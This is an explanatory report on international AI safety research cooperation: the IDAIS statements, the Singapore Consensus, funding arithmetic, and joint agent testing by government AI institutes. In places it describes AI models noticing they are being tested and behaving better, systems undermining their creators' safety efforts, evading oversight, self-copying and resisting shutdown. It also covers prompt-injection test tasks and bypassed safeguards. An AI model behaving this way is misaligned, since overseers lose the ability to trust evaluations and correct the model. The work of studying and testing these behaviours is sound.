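# International cooperation on AI safety research: the mechanisms that exist and what other fields show

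## What the calls for joint AI safety research ask for

International cooperation on AI safety research is joint work by people in different countries on AI safety techniques, which are technical methods for finding dangerous abilities or behaviour in AI systems, preventing them, and keeping the systems under human control. A few companies, most of them American or Chinese, build the frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. The idea that countries should work on safety techniques together arises because people almost everywhere use these models, and a failure or attack that begins with one can spread across borders.

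Since 2023, scientists from China and the West have together issued five statements proposing joint AI safety research to governments and companies. Ten governments and the European Union took up part of the idea in 2024. The scientists and governments all use the terms "cooperation" or "coordination", which can mean anything from agreeing on a list of research topics to giving up a third of a research budget.

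### The techniques

Developers and governments test a model by setting it tasks and scoring what it does. A structured test of this kind is an evaluation. To find out whether a model could help somebody make a biological weapon, testers might ask it why a virology experiment failed and compare its answers with those of specialists. Within two years frontier models went from well below PhD-level experts on laboratory troubleshooting to above them, as scientists who met in London in April 2026 wrote in a statement that appears, in Chinese and English, in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026). (AIR is the Institute for AI Industry Research at Tsinghua University in Beijing.)

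Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, and much of this work happens in training. In refusal training, for example, the developer shows the model many dangerous requests paired with suitable refusals, until it also declines dangerous requests it has not seen. The method is only partly effective. The London signatories called the safeguards inside current models "fragile and routinely bypassed", especially in open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and alter.

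Interpretability is the study of a model's internal workings. As a model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations, and researchers look for patterns in them that correspond to a particular concept or tendency. They can then add or subtract such a pattern while the model runs to shift its behaviour, a technique called activation steering. The Berkeley computer scientist Dawn Song presented this technique as an important tool for controlling models at a forum during the World AI Conference, China's main annual AI event. Concordia AI, an organisation that follows AI safety in China, held the forum.

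Monitoring begins once people are using the model. The developer runs a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, to flag incoming requests that look like misuse. Other kinds of monitoring include shared incident databases and automatic checks that shut a model down when somebody uses it outside the conditions for which its developer judged it safe.

Those last examples come from scientists who met in Venice in September 2024. They wrote that testing alone gives only a "coarse-grained understanding of a model", in recommendations that Gardels reproduced in full in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. They also wanted developers to submit a safety case, which is a reasoned argument, open to inspection, that a system's design makes harm improbable. Nobody yet knows how to write a convincing one for the most advanced systems, which is a large part of why these scientists keep asking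 for more research.

### The statements, from Oxford to London

The scientists' meetings are called the International Dialogues on AI Safety, or IDAIS. Yoshua Bengio of Montréal, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua, and Stuart Russell of Berkeley convened the first in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, near Oxford. Nineteen people signed the resulting statement, which appears in *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), a release from CHAI, Russell's research centre. Much of the statement concerns regulation, including registering powerful models, auditing their developers, and shutting down systems that cross certain red lines. On research, the signatories called AI safety a "global public good" that deserved public and private investment, and said that advances in it should be "shared widely". They asked for a global network of institutions dedicated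 to safety research and governance. They also said that leading developers should commit at least one third of their AI research and development spending to safety, and that governments should fund academic and non-profit work "in at least the same proportion".

For companies, that third fairly clearly means a third of research funds, as the Chinese version states explicitly. The wording for governments could mean either a third of public AI research money or a sum matching the companies' third, which would be very different amounts.

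A second dialogue, in Beijing in March 2024, dealt mainly with red lines, such as a ban on systems that can copy or improve themselves autonomously. Governments produced their own text two months later at a summit in Seoul. Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union endorsed it, but China did not. The UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024) is more tentative than the Oxford text. The leaders expressed a "shared intent to take steps toward fostering" a common scientific understanding. The steps "may include" exchanging evaluations and data sets or creating them jointly, sharing information about models "as appropriate", and setting up shared technical resources. The leaders named no sum of money or deadline. The most definite item was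 an ambition to develop an international network. Government-backed AI safety institutes, which test advanced AI and research its safety, did form one, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

In Venice that September, the scientists proposed a series of Global AI Safety and Verification Funds. States, philanthropists and companies would contribute, and the funds should eventually reach a third of AI research and development spending. The scientists had called for the same fraction at Oxford, but a company could have met that demand by spending more on its own safety staff. The Venice proposal is more demanding because the money would go to independent funds that no single developer controls.

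The word "verification" was also new. The signatories used it to mean methods that let one party check another's claims without seeing its secrets. These methods would check whether a developer's test results are genuine, whether the safeguards it describes are in place and, later, whether a foreign state has declared all its large training runs. The signatories mentioned independent audits, software that logs what happened, and mechanisms built into AI chips. They wanted international teams to develop these methods and try to defeat them, so that all sides could trust them. Tsinghua AIR's *Western and Chinese scientists* (2024) describes the general idea as making safety an area of academic and technical cooperation, even when the states disagree about other things.

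The fourth dialogue took place in Shanghai in July 2025. Its signatories thought some existing systems had already shown the ability and inclination to undermine their creators' safety efforts. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) lists their three requests: safety assurance from frontier developers, global red lines for AI behaviour that outsiders can verify, and investment in "safe-by-design" AI, which has safety built into its architecture from the start. The World AI Conference opened in the city the day after the dialogue ended. Its organisers released an action plan with some overlapping items, including more spending on interpretability and safety research and shared platforms for safety tests that countries would mutually recognise. Concordia AI doubted the plan's practical effect because it was released under the conference's name and identified no government body to carry it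 out.

*Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) counts the April 2026 meeting in London as the fifth IDAIS meeting. Its focus was narrower and more urgent, covering cyberattacks and biological misuse by people outside governments. The signatories expected such people to gain some state-level cyberattack abilities within a year. They asked governments to fund "sustained safety research" on safeguards and to help companies exchange best practices. They also asked the leading AI countries, naming the United States and China in particular, to coordinate on prevention. For testing, however, they recommended that each leading jurisdiction build domestic capacity. This is a step back from the shared evaluations in the Seoul text, but probably a realistic one, because rival states will not readily work together to test how well a model attacks computer networks.

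Two more texts followed in July 2026. The *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (Jiemian, 2026) contains a general commitment to technical monitoring and risk warning, and to keeping AI under human control. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support international work on technical and governance tools that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier" of AI research done by AI. They worried that AI would soon automate AI research and that no company or country was in a position to slow down alone. Some of these tools would presumably resemble the Venice verification methods, since an agreement to slow down would achieve little if nobody could check compliance.

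### Four tasks under one word

In these documents, cooperation includes at least four tasks: agreeing on priorities, doing the research, paying for it and sharing the results. A country can take part in one without taking part in the others.

Agreeing on priorities is the least demanding form of cooperation, and scientists have shown that they can do it. Their most thorough effort is the shared research agenda in *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) and its successor, the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026). The organisers of the 2026 version hoped it would drive investment. Governments, however, have different priorities. The organisers of a United Nations dialogue on AI governance in July 2026 collected more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. Most groups ranked safety first, and only governments ranked capacity-building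 first, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. Capacity-building means helping countries acquire the skills and equipment to use AI, and a government that has neither may reasonably care more about that than about the behaviour of models it does not build.

Joint research is harder, because many experiments need access to a frontier model's internals and a lot of compute (the computing power used to train, run or study AI models), and companies hold most of both. An outside institute can test a finished model through the same interface that customers use, but it needs the company's consent to study the model's activations or retrain it. Joint work does have an advantage for verification methods, because a state is unlikely to trust an inspection tool that its rival designed alone, however well funded the tool was.

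The Oxford signatories asked for a third of AI research spending to go to safety, a share that can be compared with practice. A Georgetown University study found that safety made up 2% of AI research, according to Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* (2024). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports the developer's own estimate, which was about 6% of its AI research and development compute in the week of 13–20 July 2026. A third would be more than five times that share. The comparison is rough because Anthropic's figure covers one company for one week and measures compute rather than spending, and safety research may spend more on salaries and less on computing than other research does. The comparison also depends on whether safety includes work such as refusal training, which protects the public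 but also helps a company make a product it can sell.

Even so, redrawing definitions would not raise the share from 6% to a third. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic said it expected its numbers to change if developers coordinated on the pace of frontier development. If that is right, the share is low partly because of competition. A speaker at Concordia AI's forum suggested a more modest target of 10% of AI research and development.

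Governments could not easily make up the difference. The US government put roughly $20.4 billion into all AI contracts and grants between 2013 and 2024, while American private investment in AI came to $285.9 billion in 2025 alone, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). A third of that private investment would be about $95 billion, more than four times the government's twelve-year total, although the scientists' request concerned research, a much narrower category. Existing pooled funds, such as the Alignment Project for alignment research, are tiny by comparison. Any scheme on the Venice scale would have to get most of its money from the companies.

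The scientists have become more selective about sharing results. They wanted advances shared widely at Oxford. In London, they wanted companies to exchange best practices and governments to exchange signs of AI-enabled attacks, but only vetted users to have access to the most dangerous biological data and capabilities.

### The arithmetic of paying and sharing

Economists call something a public good if one person's use of it leaves no less for others and nobody can easily stop others from using it. A published safety technique fits this definition well. The usual problem with public goods is free riding, where people benefit from work without helping to pay for it.

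Suppose a technique costs 10 units to develop and is worth 3 units to each of ten states, about the number that endorsed the Seoul text. The table shows each state's benefit minus its share of the cost, if everyone can use the technique.

| Who pays | Each payer is left with | Each non-payer is left with | All ten together |
|---|---|---|---|
| One state pays 10 | −7 | 3 | 20 |
| All ten pay 1 | 2 | – | 20 |
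| Nine pay 1.11 | 1.89 | 3 | 20 |
| Four pay 2.50 | 0.50 | 3 | 20 |
| All ten pay 1, and sharing costs each state 2.50 | −0.50 | – | −5 |

In the first four rows the joint gain is always 20, a benefit of 30 less a cost of 10, and only its distribution changes. No state will pay the whole cost, because it would lose 7. All ten gain if each pays 1. But a state that expects the other nine to go ahead anyway gains 3 by staying out and only 2 by joining, and if all ten reason this way, no one builds the technique. A treaty that includes all ten states is one remedy, but a smaller group could also work, because four states can split the cost and still gain slightly. Three would be too few, since each would pay 3.33 for a benefit of 3. A group of four may therefore be enough, if its members accept that the other six will benefit without paying.

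In the last row, sharing the technique also makes rivals more capable, which each state counts as a loss of 2.5. The technique is then worth only 0.5 to each state, or 5 in total, while the project costs 10. Every state ends up worse off even if they all pay their share, so a rule against free riders would not help. The project breaks even when the loss from sharing is 2 per state, and is worth doing if the loss is smaller.

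Whether a safety technique also adds to capability therefore matters a great deal. The economist Li Gan reached a related result in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), which models a single AI company that divides its compute among safety research, capability research and customers. Under the rules Gan tested, committing compute to safety before anyone knows what the safety technology will look like has little downside, unless the safety work also advances capability.

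Verification methods look most like the upper rows of the table. A method for checking an audit trail does little to help a rival build a stronger model, and it has hardly any value until the rival accepts it. Methods for filtering dangerous biological information out of training data are similar, and the London signatories asked developers to release open-source versions of them. Subjects like these are areas of mutual interest because competitors lose little by sharing and all of them gain.

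Dual-use research, which serves safety but can also make AI systems more capable or help an adversary, belongs nearer the last row. The tasks in a hacking evaluation can also be used to train a model to hack. Activation steering can weaken a model's tendency to refuse as well as strengthen it. The London signatories had the same concern about research on biological defences, and wanted scientists to structure it so that it would not also advance offensive capabilities.

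Anthropic recently acted on this reasoning. The independent evaluator METR examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, and Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from the published report. METR reported in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, on the ground that it "could accelerate other AI developers". METR remained free to publish its main conclusions about risk and to disclose which findings rested on redacted material.

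That compromise makes sense in the example. Suppose the conclusions without the evidence are worth 2 to each state instead of 3, and releasing them costs each state 0.5 instead of 2.5. The total net benefit is then 15, so a project that costs 10 is worthwhile again. The drawback is that outsiders must take the evaluator's word for the conclusions.

Real losses from sharing would not fall evenly, either. If only the two states with the strongest AI industries lost, at 4 each, the ten together would still gain 12. But after paying their 1, those two states, whose companies hold the models, would each be down 2. The other eight would gain 16 between them and could compensate the leaders with money or market access. The scientists' closest proposal came from Venice, where they suggested that states make access to their markets conditional on meeting global safety standards, but they meant this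 as a way to enforce the standards.

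## The Singapore Consensus, a shared research agenda

The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities is a list of technical problems that scientists from China, the West and elsewhere want AI safety researchers to work on. Its two editions, from May 2025 and July 2026, each came out of a meeting in Singapore called the International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety. Both cover general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do many kinds of task, and exclude AI policy research and narrow systems such as self-driving cars.

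### How the agenda is written

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, convenes the exchanges. It writes in *International Scientific Exchange 2026* that safety research needs more investment to keep pace with commercial development, and that countries can stretch limited resources by cooperating.

Singapore also has an interest of its own. Its digital minister, Josephine Teo, told the second meeting that the country cannot outspend the biggest investors in AI and hopes to attract companies and researchers by being a place where people trust the technology (Teo, 2026, *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange*). Singapore has AI partnerships with both the United States and China, according to the Singapore Government's *NAIS update*, a revision of its national AI strategy. These partnerships make it a convenient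 place for scientists from the two countries to meet.

The 2026 steering committee has 14 members. Four work at Chinese institutions: Xue Lan and Ya-Qin Zhang at Tsinghua University, Andrew Yao at the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and Zhou Bowen at the Shanghai AI Lab. Brian Tse is from Concordia AI, three members are from Singapore, and the other six work in North America. The 2025 committee had eight members, only two of them from China. All four scientists who convened the Oxford dialogue in 2023 are on the 2026 committee, so the Consensus comes partly from the same group as the IDAIS statements.

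The committee prepared a consultation draft for the first edition of the *Singapore Consensus* (Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025) from the International AI Safety Report, a review of scientific evidence, and from 13 existing agendas and frameworks, including ones by Anthropic, OpenAI and the UK's AI safety institute. The organisers sent the draft to everyone attending the exchange, then revised it over several rounds of written and spoken comments. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) updated the text in much the same way. IMDA, Concordia AI and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, supplied the secretariat.

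This procedure tends to produce a list that nobody strongly objects to. The 2026 edition reports a high level of agreement on priorities but acknowledges that contributors disagree about how to rank them. Contributors to the 2025 edition took part as individuals, so an OpenAI employee's participation does not commit OpenAI to anything.

The 2026 edition has more than 100 contributors, from 13 countries according to the document itself and 12 according to the Singapore Government. They include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, and of the Chinese companies Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance and Huawei. None of those four Chinese companies had staff on the 2025 list, where the contributors from China came from universities and research institutes. The British, Japanese and South Korean AI safety institutes and the European Union's AI Office took part in both years.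 The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research body, joined in 2026. Neither edition lists anyone from a US federal agency.

### The four areas of research

The Singapore Consensus sorts the research problems into risk assessment, development, control and societal resilience. It calls this defence in depth, meaning that if one layer of protection fails, another may still prevent or limit the harm.

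Risk assessment means finding out how likely and how severe a harm is. One open problem is that some frontier models can tell when they are being tested, and may then behave better than in ordinary use. Bengio and colleagues give the example of Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour. Apollo noticed that Anthropic's Claude 4.6 often said it was being tested, and concluded that its evaluations could not provide reliable evidence of the model's alignment. Researchers could remove the cues that reveal a test, or design tests that are harder to game. Neither approach is easy to check, because a model may notice a test without saying so.

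One hard problem in development, which covers methods applied before release, is making open-weight models resistant to tampering. Anyone who has a model's files can fine-tune it, or train it a little further on chosen examples, to restore knowledge that the developer tried to remove. The best methods for removing knowledge from a finished model withstand only a few hundred steps of such training. A more promising approach is to keep dangerous text out of the training data. In an experiment by O'Brien and colleagues, cited in the 2026 paper, filtering out text on biological hazards made a model more than ten times as resistant to relearning the material as methods applied after the main training did. Nobody yet knows which other kinds of knowledge this works for, or how to filter well across the whole web.

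Research on control deals with systems already in use. One open problem is how people can use a weaker but more trusted model to supervise a stronger one that may try to evade oversight.

Societal resilience is preparation for the failures that safeguards don't prevent. New models have increased the number of real vulnerabilities found in some critical software by more than 1,000%. Finding a vulnerability helps defenders only if somebody writes a fix and users install it before an attacker exploits the flaw, so the Singapore Consensus calls for technology that gets fixes out faster, including to critical infrastructure. This work seems well suited to international cooperation because much of it doesn't require access to a frontier model's internals.

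### From three areas to four

Resilience was a subsection at the end of the control section in the 2025 edition. The 2026 edition gave it its own section because misuse and malfunctions had increased and prevention was not enough to stop them. In one large competition, participants found more than 60,000 ways past the safeguards of 19 AI products.

Open-weight models strengthen the case for resilience research. The Singapore Consensus estimates that they are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed models, depending on the ability. If a closed model acquires a dangerous ability, an open one will probably have it within about a year, and the open model's developer can neither monitor its use nor withdraw it. Safeguards on the closed model therefore mainly delay wider access to the ability, and resilience research is about how to use that time.

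AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer or online with little supervision, were the other main reason for an update. The 2026 edition has a companion report with ten principles for managing agents, including that an agent should have only the access it needs for its task (least privilege) and that people should always be able to interrupt it. The companion report draws on what leading developers already do, so it is closer to a guide for companies than to a list of unsolved problems.

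A less conspicuous change concerns mechanisms built into AI chips. The 2025 Singapore Consensus described these as tools that let a provider of computing power know what its customers were running. The 2026 version called for chips that produce a trustworthy statement of who is running what, where and how much, while keeping the details from the provider unless the customer agrees. Regulators and the other parties to an international agreement could rely on such statements. This is essentially the verification research that the scientists in Venice wanted, and the 2026 version described it as an area of mutual interest.

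The new edition also has a note for policymakers that sorts the research under seven headings, including child safety, mental health and cyber misuse. According to the child safety entry, the science is fairly mature, and the main obstacles are that companies have not agreed on standards or adopted the methods. The edition also says that existing methods could probably have prevented some recent incidents, and concludes that scientific progress may not be the main bottleneck in those cases.

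### What rivals can safely share

For the idea of areas of mutual interest, the Consensus cites *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), which compares the risks of cooperation across four research topics. The 2025 edition of the Consensus defines these areas as research that developers would find it in their own interest to share widely, while the 2026 edition defines them as research on which collaboration carries minimal downside risk. The newer definition is easier to satisfy, but it doesn't account for free riding, which can keep a technique from being developed even when sharing it is harmless.

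Both editions compare AI developers with Boeing and Airbus, which compete for sales but collaborate on safety information and standards. The reasoning is that such safety advances give a company little competitive edge, whereas one bad accident can put people off the whole technology.

The comparison works best for incident reporting. Aircraft makers pool accident data, and the 2026 paper proposes that AI companies and countries set up shared reporting too. *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting* (Lee, 2026) reports from a September forum that Tan Kiat How, a Singaporean minister, also listed incident reporting among the subjects on which countries could agree. But an air crash is public, and investigators can examine the wreckage. When somebody misuses an AI model, the developer may be the only party that knows, and it may prefer to keep quiet. The United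 States and China might also reasonably worry that the other would use a detailed report on an AI-enabled cyberattack as a weapon, a fear that Boeing and Airbus have no reason to hold about accident reports.

Shared filters for training data, which remove material such as protocols for making biological weapons, are among the 2026 edition's easiest examples of cooperation. A rival that receives a filter gains no new ability, but it saves money because testing a filter properly requires training a model on the filtered data, which is slow and expensive. Developers in different countries could contribute filters for the languages they know best. Every developer benefits when others use the filters, since a single capable open-weight model trained without them makes the dangerous knowledge available to everyone.

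The paper says that no developer benefits from having this content in its training data. That is nearly true of child abuse images but less true of biology. An imprecise filter will also remove legitimate science, and a developer that skips it might sell a better model to drug companies. So the filter may be easy to share, but using it still puts a developer at a disadvantage, which leaves room for free riding. Sharing is also a security risk, because somebody could use a good filter for weapons protocols to collect the material it flags. The London signatories wanted open-source filters, but developers may be wiser to exchange filters for the most dangerous material privately.

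Capability elicitation, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can so that testers do not underestimate the danger, is much harder to share. Testers may give the model better tools and instructions, let it make many attempts, or fine-tune it so that it stops refusing. Tegmark and colleagues thought that a company or country might well want to warn others if it found that a new system could help criminals, but that methods for drawing out more dangerous abilities "could be sensitive to share". Recipients could use such a method to reproduce the danger, rather than just learn where to look for it. Many of the same techniques also make a model better at ordinary paid work.

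Secrecy is risky here too. If one country's testers are much better at elicitation, the other country's may pass a dangerous model. In the earlier arithmetic, sharing the better method has both a high value and a high loss, and it is hard to say in general which is larger.

The corresponding passage in the 2026 edition calls for more reliable ways to elicit specific harmful abilities and describes better evaluation of dangerous capabilities as a shared global interest. It omits the 2025 warning. Elsewhere, the 2026 edition excludes "sensitive intellectual property" from the topics it considers safe to share, but trade secrets are not the main worry when a method could help an attacker. The 2025 version seems better on this point. A workable compromise might be to share risk thresholds, which both editions list as an area of mutual interest. Two countries can agree that no released model should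 help a novice make a pathogen without telling each other how they elicit harmful abilities from their models.

### The evidence behind the agenda

The Consensus is a companion to the International AI Safety Report, which reviews what scientists know about the abilities and risks of general-purpose AI and about methods for managing those risks. Yoshua Bengio chairs the Report. The UK government published the current edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which has more than 90 named authors. According to the 2026 Consensus, 29 national governments back the Report. The figure in the 2025 Consensus was 33, though that may have included international organisations.

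A team of researchers writes the Report. Senior advisers and a panel with members nominated by governments comment on drafts, but the writers have the final say. The Report makes no policy recommendations, which probably helps governments with very different policies support it.

The two documents differ in how they treat loss of control, where AI systems escape human control with no clear way to regain it. The Report's first edition recorded that experts disagreed widely about its likelihood in the next several years. Some thought it implausible, some likely, and others gave it a modest probability but took it seriously because the harm would be so severe. The Consensus treats this disagreement as a reason for research. It calls for measuring the abilities a model would need to evade control, such as copying itself or resisting shutdown, and how often the model uses them.

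Agreement between the Consensus and the Report should not count as independent confirmation. The Consensus draws on the Report for its research proposals, and its main chapters cite the matching chapters of the Report. Bengio has a leading role in both, and Stephen Casper and Sören Mindermann, two of the three lead writers of the 2026 Consensus, also co-wrote the Report. A United Nations scientific panel published a preliminary assessment in July 2026 and may eventually give governments a second opinion.

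### Whether it moves money or people

The organisers want the agenda to have practical effects. One stated aim of *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* is to "spur international research collaboration". At the second exchange, Teo said she was encouraged by "offers of funding" for projects the Consensus had prioritised. She did not say who had made the offers or how much they were worth.

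No funder, institute or company appears to have announced since then that it is choosing projects from the list. Singapore is the most likely place for such a programme, but the evidence there is thin. In January 2026 the government committed more than S$1 billion over five years to public AI research, according to the digital ministry MDDI's *Singapore Invests Over S$1 billion in National AI Research and Development Plan* (2026). Responsible AI is one of several priorities for the new research centres, but the ministry did not mention the Consensus. In the national strategy update of May 2026, the government committed to investing in AI safety and security research through those centres, but did not say how much.

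A smaller scheme is even harder to attribute to the Consensus. *AI Research-Governance* (2025), from the national research programme AI Singapore, offers up to S$1.2 million per project for work that combines technical researchers with experts in the humanities and social sciences. The call was announced on 15 April 2025, eleven days before the first exchange, so the Consensus cannot have been the reason for it. IMDA also formed a partnership with Microsoft on frontier AI safety in June 2026, which CNA's *Singapore deepens AI safety push with IMDA-Microsoft partnership* (2026) reported less than a month after the second exchange. The announcement does not tie the partnership to the agenda, though the timing suggests a possible link.

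People cite the Singapore Consensus, for example in the footnotes of *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), a governance report from November. *Strengthening global AI Safety*, written by IMDA officials, describes it as a common language for countries that want to coordinate their research. A common language may be useful, particularly for governments in Southeast Asia that are only starting to fund such work, but citing the document requires no commitment to act on it.

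The Singapore Consensus is hard for a funder to use because it sets no budget, lead institution or deadline for any of the research. It also covers most of the field, from child safety to chip design, without ranking the topics, so it doesn't help a funder with limited money decide what to leave out. Ranking them would probably have reduced agreement among the contributors.

Any influence would also be hard to detect. The first edition drew on agendas by Anthropic, OpenAI and the UK institute, which were already doing safety research. If one of them now funds work on evaluation awareness, it is following its own priorities as much as those of the Consensus. Better evidence would be a call for proposals that names items from the Consensus, or a project on one of those items by Chinese and Western partners who had not worked together before.

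The effect on attendance is easier to see. Four large Chinese technology companies that had sent no staff in 2025 sent some in 2026, and they discussed the same draft as their American competitors. So far, the Chinese and American companies have worked together on the text but not on any of the experiments it describes.

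## Joint testing by government AI institutes

Government institutes have gone further than the contributors to the Singapore Consensus by running experiments together. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network) consists of the bodies that test AI for nine countries and the European Union. Its members published three joint testing exercises between November 2024 and July 2025, and a guide to testing methods in July 2026. The exercises were mostly about how to test, so the members learned more about evaluations than about the models.

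### From Seoul to San Francisco

Gina Raimondo, then the US commerce secretary, announced the International Network of AI Safety Institutes at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Germany and Italy had endorsed the Seoul statement and were potential members. But that September the US government confirmed Kenya as the last founding member, according to *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a report from the Washington think tank CSIS. The other members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member, although it attended the first summit in the series, at Bletchley Park in England, as Silicon UK's *US To Host International Network of AI Safety Institutes In November* noted.

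The members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with the United States as chair. Their *Mission statement* (2024) lists four areas of work: research on the risks and capabilities of advanced AI, common practices for testing it, shared ways of interpreting the tests, and inclusion, which meant sharing information and tools with countries at all levels of development. It qualifies each area with "as appropriate" or "where appropriate".

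The institutes were new and unequally funded. Most had budgets of around $10 million a year, but the British institute had about £50 million. The more established institutes had 20 to 30 staff. Kenya and Australia had not yet said whether they would set up an institute. CSIS, whose report Microsoft funded, advised the members to do a few specific projects well, partly because the law might stop some of them from sharing sensitive information about models. Testing was an obvious choice, since most of the institutes already planned to do it.

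### The first two exercises

For the pilot in October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. They used three public benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. At least two of these were probably saturated, meaning models already scored too well for the results to distinguish between them. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes used them anyway because the purpose was to learn how to run a test jointly. Technical staff met every week and wrote down choices that a single team might make without much thought, such as how much randomness to allow in the model's answers.

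The second exercise, which the members presented in Paris in February 2025, tested whether a model's safeguards also work in languages other than English. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) pieces together each institute's role. Japan translated the questions into ten languages, and Singapore ran more than 6,000 translated prompts on two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B. Another AI model scored the answers, and people then checked the scores. The AI's scores differed from the human ones more than 5% of the time in six of the ten languages, and 18.9% of the time in Japanese. In Kiswahili, the tested models sometimes gave a disclaimer followed by part of the harmful instructions. The British institute led a separate set of cybersecurity tests.

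Even with detailed instructions, reviewers of the same language could read an answer differently. Singapore AISI's *Improving methodologies for AI model evaluations across global languages* therefore recommends settling the grading criteria in advance and running the tests on common software. (AISI stands for AI safety institute.)

### How the third exercise worked

The third exercise, published in July 2025, was the Network's largest. It tested AI agents, which are harder to assess than chatbots because testers must examine what an agent does as well as what it says. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives a full account. Singapore led a strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the United Kingdom led one on cybersecurity. The list of participants includes every member except the United States.

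In Singapore's strand, the institutes first gathered tasks. Few public benchmarks for agents existed, so they adapted some written for chatbots, turning requests for instructions into requests for action. France contributed tasks from the AgentDojo benchmark, and Kenya wrote ten new ones on phishing, impersonation and other fraud. The final set had 156 tasks and used simulated tools so that an agent's mistakes could not hurt anybody.

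There were three kinds of task. In the first, the user asked for something harmful, such as a fake passport, and the agent passed if it refused. In the second, the user's request was harmless, but a file or web page the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to send the user's money or private data to somebody else. The agent passed if it did the job and ignored the instruction. In the third, the request was harmless but easy to carry out unsafely. For example, an agent might have to post tweets from a file in which one tweet contained a password. It could pass by leaving that tweet out or by asking the user what to do.

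The institutes then translated everything from English into Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. Nine versions of 156 tasks made 1,404 in total, though UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* gives the total as about 1,500. The tools were the difficult part to translate, because the agent would fail for reasons unrelated to safety if a translator changed a name in a task but not in the matching tool. Some translations also needed local knowledge. For the Hindi version, Singapore's team replaced M-Pesa, the mobile payment service in the Kenyan tasks, with Airtel Money.

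Singapore ran the main tests on its own software, Moonshot, using two models as agents and two others as judges of the agents' behaviour. The members did not name the models. France tried a different agent and different instructions for the judges, while South Korea varied the model's size and the randomness of its output.

Singapore then sent the other institutes a record of each attempt, including the agent's reasoning and every use of a tool, along with a guide to labelling it. Human annotators in each institute decided whether the agent had passed. Singapore kept the AI judges' verdicts on a separate sheet so that they would not influence the annotators, a change that participants had asked for after the second exercise. Australia, Japan and South Korea also checked Singapore's labels for the English version. Finally, the institutes analysed the results for their own languages, and Singapore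 led the overall analysis.

### How the agents and judges did

The table gives the results of the fraud and leakage strand.

| Model | Role | Measure | Average across languages | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: larger, closed | Agent | Pass rate | 46% | 33% and 57% |
| B: smaller, open-weight | Agent | Pass rate | 23% | 14% and 35% |
| C: large, closed | Judge | Disagreement with humans | 23% | 15% and 36% |
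| D: smaller, open-weight | Judge | Disagreement with humans | 28% | 23% and 41% |

Model A did best in English and Model B in French. In the second exercise, which involved only conversation, the best results had been about 99%. The models and questions were different, so the comparison is only rough, but it suggests that safeguards work less well when a model can act.

Model A's pass rate was 46%. An agent failed if it did something harmful, refused a harmless request or could not get the tools to work, so Model A did not necessarily do harm in the other 54% of cases. Execution failures affected about 30% of harmless tasks in English. The pass rate therefore combines safety with competence, and an agent can improve on one while getting worse on the other.

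When the user's request was harmless, both models did better in Farsi than in English, even if somebody had planted a malicious instruction. Canada's team looked at the records and concluded that the models were worse at following instructions in Farsi, including malicious ones. When an agent started a harmful task, it often finished in English but got only partway in Farsi. The team expected the models to become less safe in Farsi as they became more capable.

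The AI judges rated one request harmless even though the user wanted to move money out of stolen accounts. In another task, a judge recorded both that the agent had begun the harmful task and that it had refused outright. The judges were more lenient than people in most languages, and least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Human checking is slow, so institutes would like to automate it. But if all of Model C's disagreements with people had been on the lenient side, using it without human checks would have raised the measured pass rate by 23 percentage points.

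### Temperature, tokens and broken tasks

The cybersecurity strand used 79 fairly easy hacking puzzles from a benchmark called Intercode and 40 professional-level ones from Cybench. In each puzzle, an agent has to find a hidden piece of text. The British institute, the EU's AI Office and Australia first ran two open-weight models, E and F, with the same settings to check that their systems matched. Each then changed different settings to see the effect. Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped to analyse the results. In one set of runs, the better model succeeded in about two thirds of its attempts on Intercode and a tenth on Cybench.

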